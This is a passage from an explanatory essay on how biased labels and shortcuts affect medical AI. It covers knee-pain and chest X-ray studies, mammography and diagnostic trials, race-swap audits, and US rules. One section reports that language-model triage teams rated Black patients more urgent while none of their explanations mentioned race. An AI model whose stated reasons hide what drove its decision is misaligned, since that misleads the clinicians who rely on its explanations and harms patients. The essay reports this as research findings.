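Even so, a better label can help a lot when the problem is how doctors measure a disease. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, this led some people to wonder whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

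In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested another possibility, that the X-rays showed damage the grades missed. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project whose participants had knee X-rays and answered questions about their pain. The team trained a model on 2,877 participants to predict their reported pain from the X-rays alone, then tested it on 1,295 others.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. Among people with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for about 9 percent of it. Among people with the same score from the model, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43 percent. When the team left Black patients out of the training data, the model accounted for much less of the gap.

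Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite this study when they warn against labels taken from clinical scores that underestimate Black patients' disease. The study could matter a lot in practice, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. When the researchers simulated a rule for surgery that used the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 percent. They didn't test whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

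### Beer and refried beans

A later study of X-rays from the same project is a reason for caution. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained models to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The models reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although there is no medical reason why a knee should reveal either.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the models used shortcuts, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic where staff took the picture. Presumably people's diets varied between clinics too, so recognising the clinic would have helped a model predict what the patient ate. The researchers had little success removing the shortcuts. When they kept a model from using one, Hill said, it would "instead learn another it previously ignored".

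Some shortcuts come directly from the care a patient has received. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a paper on detecting shortcuts, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model like this may fail on untreated patients, who need it most.

The beer result shows that a model can predict something from an X-ray without finding its cause in the knee. This matters for the pain study because models can recover demographic details from medical images, as *SHORTKIT-ML* also notes. If the pain model had only learned to recognise Black patients' X-rays and give them higher pain scores, the racial gap would shrink among patients with the same score even if the model had found no damage. Pictures of which parts of an image influenced a model don't settle whether this happened, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026)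 points out that the refried-bean model also produced such pictures, and they were spurious.

Pierson's team had anticipated much of this. Their model still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the radiologists' grade. They also found no sign that it depended on a particular clinic. This is good evidence that the model learned something beyond race. Knee damage is also far more likely to cause pain than to cause a dislike of beans. But the checks don't rule out that shortcuts contributed to the 43 percent. The pain result is probably right in direction, but its size is less certain. Testing the model on X-rays from unrelated hospitals would reduce that doubt, and a trial of surgery would show whether the patients it identifies benefit.

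### Two tests from 2026

Two recent studies used better standards of truth than an ordinary hospital record to compare AI with doctors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. They counted the cancers found at screening and those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. This count includes cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed, in women whom a label based on the radiologists' opinion would have recorded as healthy.

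Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of these cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Because the trial assigned the type of screening at random, it also comes close to answering the question that Tal says doctors ask, which is what would happen to similar patients under a different decision. The main uncertainty is how much the extra detection helps. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance, and some of the extra tumours found at screening may have been slow-growing and never have caused harm. The trial reported results by age and breast density but didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the benefit was equal across racial and ethnic groups.

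In a study published in *Science*, Microsoft compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

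The study judged the AI's answers against each case's final diagnosis. For the journal's cases, this is a much better label than a billing code, because doctors had usually investigated the patient at length before publication. But a patient whose doctor dismissed their symptoms without ordering tests is unlikely to become a published case. The study therefore shows that AI can reach the right diagnosis in cases that doctors eventually solved, but it provides less evidence about patients whose illness doctors never looked for. The scores are averages over each set of cases, so they can't show whether the system does equally well for women and men or for patients of different races.

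## What the authors recommend, and what has followed

Ghassemi and Nsoesie end their article with four recommendations, each addressed to particular people:

1. Machine learning researchers should recognise that labels can carry the bias of past care. They should also break their data down by group, to see who is included and who is missing, and question what the data or the model assume about those groups.
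2. Clinicians and health care institutions should apply "do no harm" to algorithms. This means asking how an algorithm uses patients' information and auditing it regularly to check that it provides equal care.
3. Everyone who develops or uses these algorithms should study the history of discrimination in medicine and adopt anti-racist policies and practices.
4. Machine learning researchers should borrow from fields that have studied bias thoroughly, such as causal inference, and use reporting standards such as CONSORT-AI.

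Breaking data down by group is the easiest advice to follow, provided the records include group membership. But Ghassemi and Nsoesie don't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. They assign audits to clinicians and health care institutions, again without specifying the groups, the acceptable gap, or how often to audit.

Ghassemi and Nsoesie recommend anti-racist practice but don't say how to test whether it has worked. A hospital could train its staff every year and never find out whether its algorithms had become fairer. Their one practical reason for recommending it is that people who don't recognise discrimination won't make the effort to collect demographic data, and without those data nobody can measure the harm.

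Causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, offers something more exact. The article names three of its terms without defining them:

- **Selection bias** arises when the patients in the data differ from the patients of interest in a way that distorts the result. A sepsis model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test may have this fault.
- **Measurement bias** is a systematic difference between the recorded value and the true one, as when an oximeter reads too high on dark skin.
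- **Confounding bias** arises when something else affects both of the things a researcher is comparing. If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, those patients may die more often even if the drug helps.

These terms are more useful to a researcher than the article's broad definition of bias because each suggests a remedy, such as including different patients, using a better instrument or comparing patients who are equally sick. But to apply them, a researcher has to know, or assume, how the data came about. CONSORT-AI is also specific, but it's a checklist for reporting randomized trials of AI, and many models are never tested in one.

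Others have made the advice on labels easier to apply. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers ask whether what they are predicting is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But practice may be lagging. The review *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* found that only two of eight studies had looked for inaccurate or incomplete entries by clinicians or devices, and none had assessed how device errors might affect the model's results.

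### When the audit uses the same labels

An auditor usually compares a model's output with the same kind of labels it was trained on. In the invented hospital described earlier, doctors recorded 180 of the 200 cases in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. A perfect model would flag all 400 cases. An auditor using the hospital's labels would count 20 false alarms in group A and 80 in group B, and might conclude that the model overdiagnoses group B. A model that flagged only the recorded cases would get a perfect score in both groups. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the general point that systematic label errors can't be detected if the test data contain the same errors.

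Ghassemi's own work became the subject of a dispute about this. A month before the *Patterns* article appeared, she and her co-authors published *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays, 707,626 images in all, to predict the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled healthy.

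In the collection that recorded race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. The models were also less likely to wrongly flag healthy people in these groups as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. They admitted that their labels were "not an unbiased ground truth" and suggested that the models were amplifying a bias in doctors' diagnoses.

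The pattern depended on the data and on the measure. In one of the three collections, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The team also calculated what share of the patients the model called healthy were ill according to the label. This share was lower for women than for men and lower for younger people than for older ones, partly because fewer of the young patients were sick. An auditor who hasn't decided beforehand which error matters could report either result.

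Two critiques followed in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that the groups differed in age and in how common disease was. A model gives each X-ray a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. If more people in a group are healthy, its scores for "no finding" will tend to be higher, so with a shared threshold, the model will classify more of its sick patients as healthy. This can happen even if every label is correct. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu made a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari's team published a reply to both critiques.

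The groups did differ in these ways. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, report that in the collection with the racial gaps, 38 percent of Black patients' scans were labeled "no finding", compared with 29 percent of white patients'. When they resampled the test data to even out such differences, the gaps shrank but didn't disappear.

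Bernhardt and colleagues also warned that a fair model can look unfair if doctors have missed disease in one group, as in the invented hospital. That explanation doesn't fit the X-ray results well, because missed disease would show up as extra false alarms in the underserved groups, and these models produced fewer.

Software had assigned the labels from radiologists' reports, and many were wrong. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), which Ghassemi co-wrote, a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1 percent of the labels. The error rate was highest for patients over 80 but didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so the software probably didn't cause the racial gaps. The radiologist saw only the written reports, however, so the check couldn't reveal disease that the original doctor had missed.

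The broadest evidence on the racial gaps comes from *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026), in which Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. No model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, differed significantly between racial groups. With the same threshold for every group, however, false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

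This suggests that a hospital could often reduce the gaps by adjusting thresholds, without training a new model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to using a separate threshold for each group, because small groups provide too little data to set one reliably and racial categories have unclear boundaries. Lotfinia's team also relied on the recorded labels, so equal ranking means only that the models' rankings agreed with those labels equally well in each group.

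The 2021 study found a real difference in error rates, which could harm patients if a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor sees first. It didn't establish that the models had learned the difference from biased diagnoses. Auditors can learn more by checking a model against a better standard than its training labels. Obermeyer's team used laboratory results, and the Swedish mammography trial counted cancers diagnosed after screening.

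### Changing only the patient's race

Another kind of audit needs no labels. The auditor gives the model two patient descriptions that are identical except for the stated race, and compares the answers. The catheterization experiment with filmed actors used the same idea.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this with 120 real emergency cases. They formed teams of five copies of a language model, which discussed each case and assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tested five models with four patterns of communication and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions more urgent on average, and in the other three there was no gap.

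The direction was very consistent, but the effect was small. The average gaps for the 20 combinations ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 would arise if five patients in every 100 moved up one level.

If the models were copying past undertreatment of Black patients, one would expect the opposite result. The finding counts against the article's stronger claim that algorithms trained on biased data "will replicate or exacerbate" the bias. It's weaker evidence about models trained on hospital records, because language models learn from a wide range of text and not mainly from one hospital's decisions. Developers also train language models to avoid discriminatory answers, which may have led these models to overcorrect. Wang and colleagues didn't test what caused the result.

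They still regard the extra urgency as a harm, because emergency departments have limited staff and unnecessary tests carry risks. The models had no information that a particular patient had been undertreated, so they were responding to the label "Black" and not to need. This weakens the argument that a little extra urgency might make up for undertreatment elsewhere.

The bias would be hard to notice without the paired comparison. In one part of the study, the models had to explain their decisions. They gave 1,983 explanations in runs where the two versions got different triage levels, and none mentioned race. Telling the models to correct their own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Leaving race out of the case descriptions necessarily removed the gap, and accuracy barely changed.

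A race-swap audit can also miss bias, because it changes only the stated race. The algorithm that used costs as a proxy for illness would have passed, since race wasn't one of its inputs, and so would a tool that relies on missed appointments. Hospitals need both kinds of audit, though a race swap can't detect bias in the labels and a comparison with biased labels may not detect it either.

### From better data to better behaviour

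In February 2022 Ghassemi told Nadis that "the only way to get better health care is to get better data". She complained that researchers got little credit for collecting data, and that hospitals had little reason to give away data they could sell to a company for millions.

*Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care* (Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi, 2023) proposes treating biased data as artifacts, much as an archaeologist learns about a society from what it left behind. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2023), Ghassemi compared the data to "a cracked mirror holding up a reflection". On this view, the $1,800 gap in spending between equally sick Black and white patients makes cost a bad label, but it's also evidence that Black patients were getting less care.

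*Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, a letter published in response by Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023), discusses a problem that Ferryman and colleagues had acknowledged, the lack of data on race and ethnicity, especially for underserved groups. This seriously limits the idea, because nobody can find a disparity in records that don't say which group each patient belongs to, and patients who never reached a doctor have no records.

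Nsoesie and Ghassemi (2024) later made a more concrete proposal together in *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*. They argue that medical AI should come with a responsible-use label like the one on a prescription drug. (Here "label" means a product description, not the answer that a model learns to predict.) Eva (2024), summarizing the proposal on a technology ethics blog, lists the label's headings as approved usage, unapproved usage, potential side effects, warnings and precautions, adverse reactions, use in specific populations, completed studies, and the algorithm's "ingredients", such as its training data.

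In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi gave the example of a language model that turns doctors' notes into billing codes. Its developer has tested it and found that it overbills for some conditions. The label would disclose this and warn hospitals against using the same model to decide who sees a specialist. Developers and the organisations that deploy the models would write the labels, and somebody, possibly an agency of the US health department, would check the claims before the models were used.

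This is much easier to act on than the 2022 advice, because anyone can see whether a product has a label and whether a section is blank. But the section on specific populations would depend on the developer's own tests. If those tests used biased diagnoses, the label could mislead doctors into thinking a model works equally well for everyone.

By April 2026 Ghassemi no longer put her main hope in better records. She told GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that we are "unlikely to ever get" perfect data from perfect doctors in a perfect health system. She questioned whether developers should train models to imitate people at all. Instead, experts could mark where doctors had acted correctly in medical records. Developers could then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to bring the model closer to ideal behaviour than to observed behaviour.

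The change is fairly small, because expertly marked records are also better data, and Ghassemi already wanted to learn from the best-performing doctors in 2022. The new requirement is that someone judge each action before a model learns from it. This helps when experts can recognise a mistake in hindsight, but it doesn't help with a bias they share. A panel of the doctors from the catheterization study might well have approved of the lower referral rate for Black women. In the knee study, the radiologists' grades were the problem, and patients' own reports of pain were the better label.

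Ghassemi is sceptical of software that writes up doctors' notes. She thinks it is well intended, but said that deployments that measured clinical behaviour or patient outcomes "haven't shown any benefit". That is too sweeping if it includes benefits to doctors. In a randomized trial at UCLA, published in 2025, one of the two tools tested cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth. But saving doctors time doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, so the trial doesn't contradict her on outcomes. She also complains more broadly that hospitals choose AI mainly to save money.

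She is much more hopeful about tasks that people do badly or can't do, such as detecting breast cancer before it causes symptoms. The Swedish trial supports her, at least on detection. She also mentioned endometriosis, which doctors often diagnose late, and choosing drug combinations for diabetes. Endometriosis is harder for AI than breast cancer screening because a patient who waits years for a diagnosis has years of records that count her as not having the disease. A model trained on those records could learn to diagnose it just as late.

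### Federal rules in the United States

US regulators have turned parts of this advice into law. Under a 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, health care providers that receive federal funding must not discriminate through their use of "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler clinical formulas. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

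The general ban covers any tool, but the duty to search is about inputs. That duty suits race corrections well, since the race term is in the formula, but it suits biased labels less well. A hospital could list every input to the cost algorithm without noticing that the racial bias came from what the algorithm was predicting.

A separate federal rule required disclosures similar to the labels that Nsoesie and Ghassemi proposed. From January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic record systems had to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data and any fairness tests. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements.
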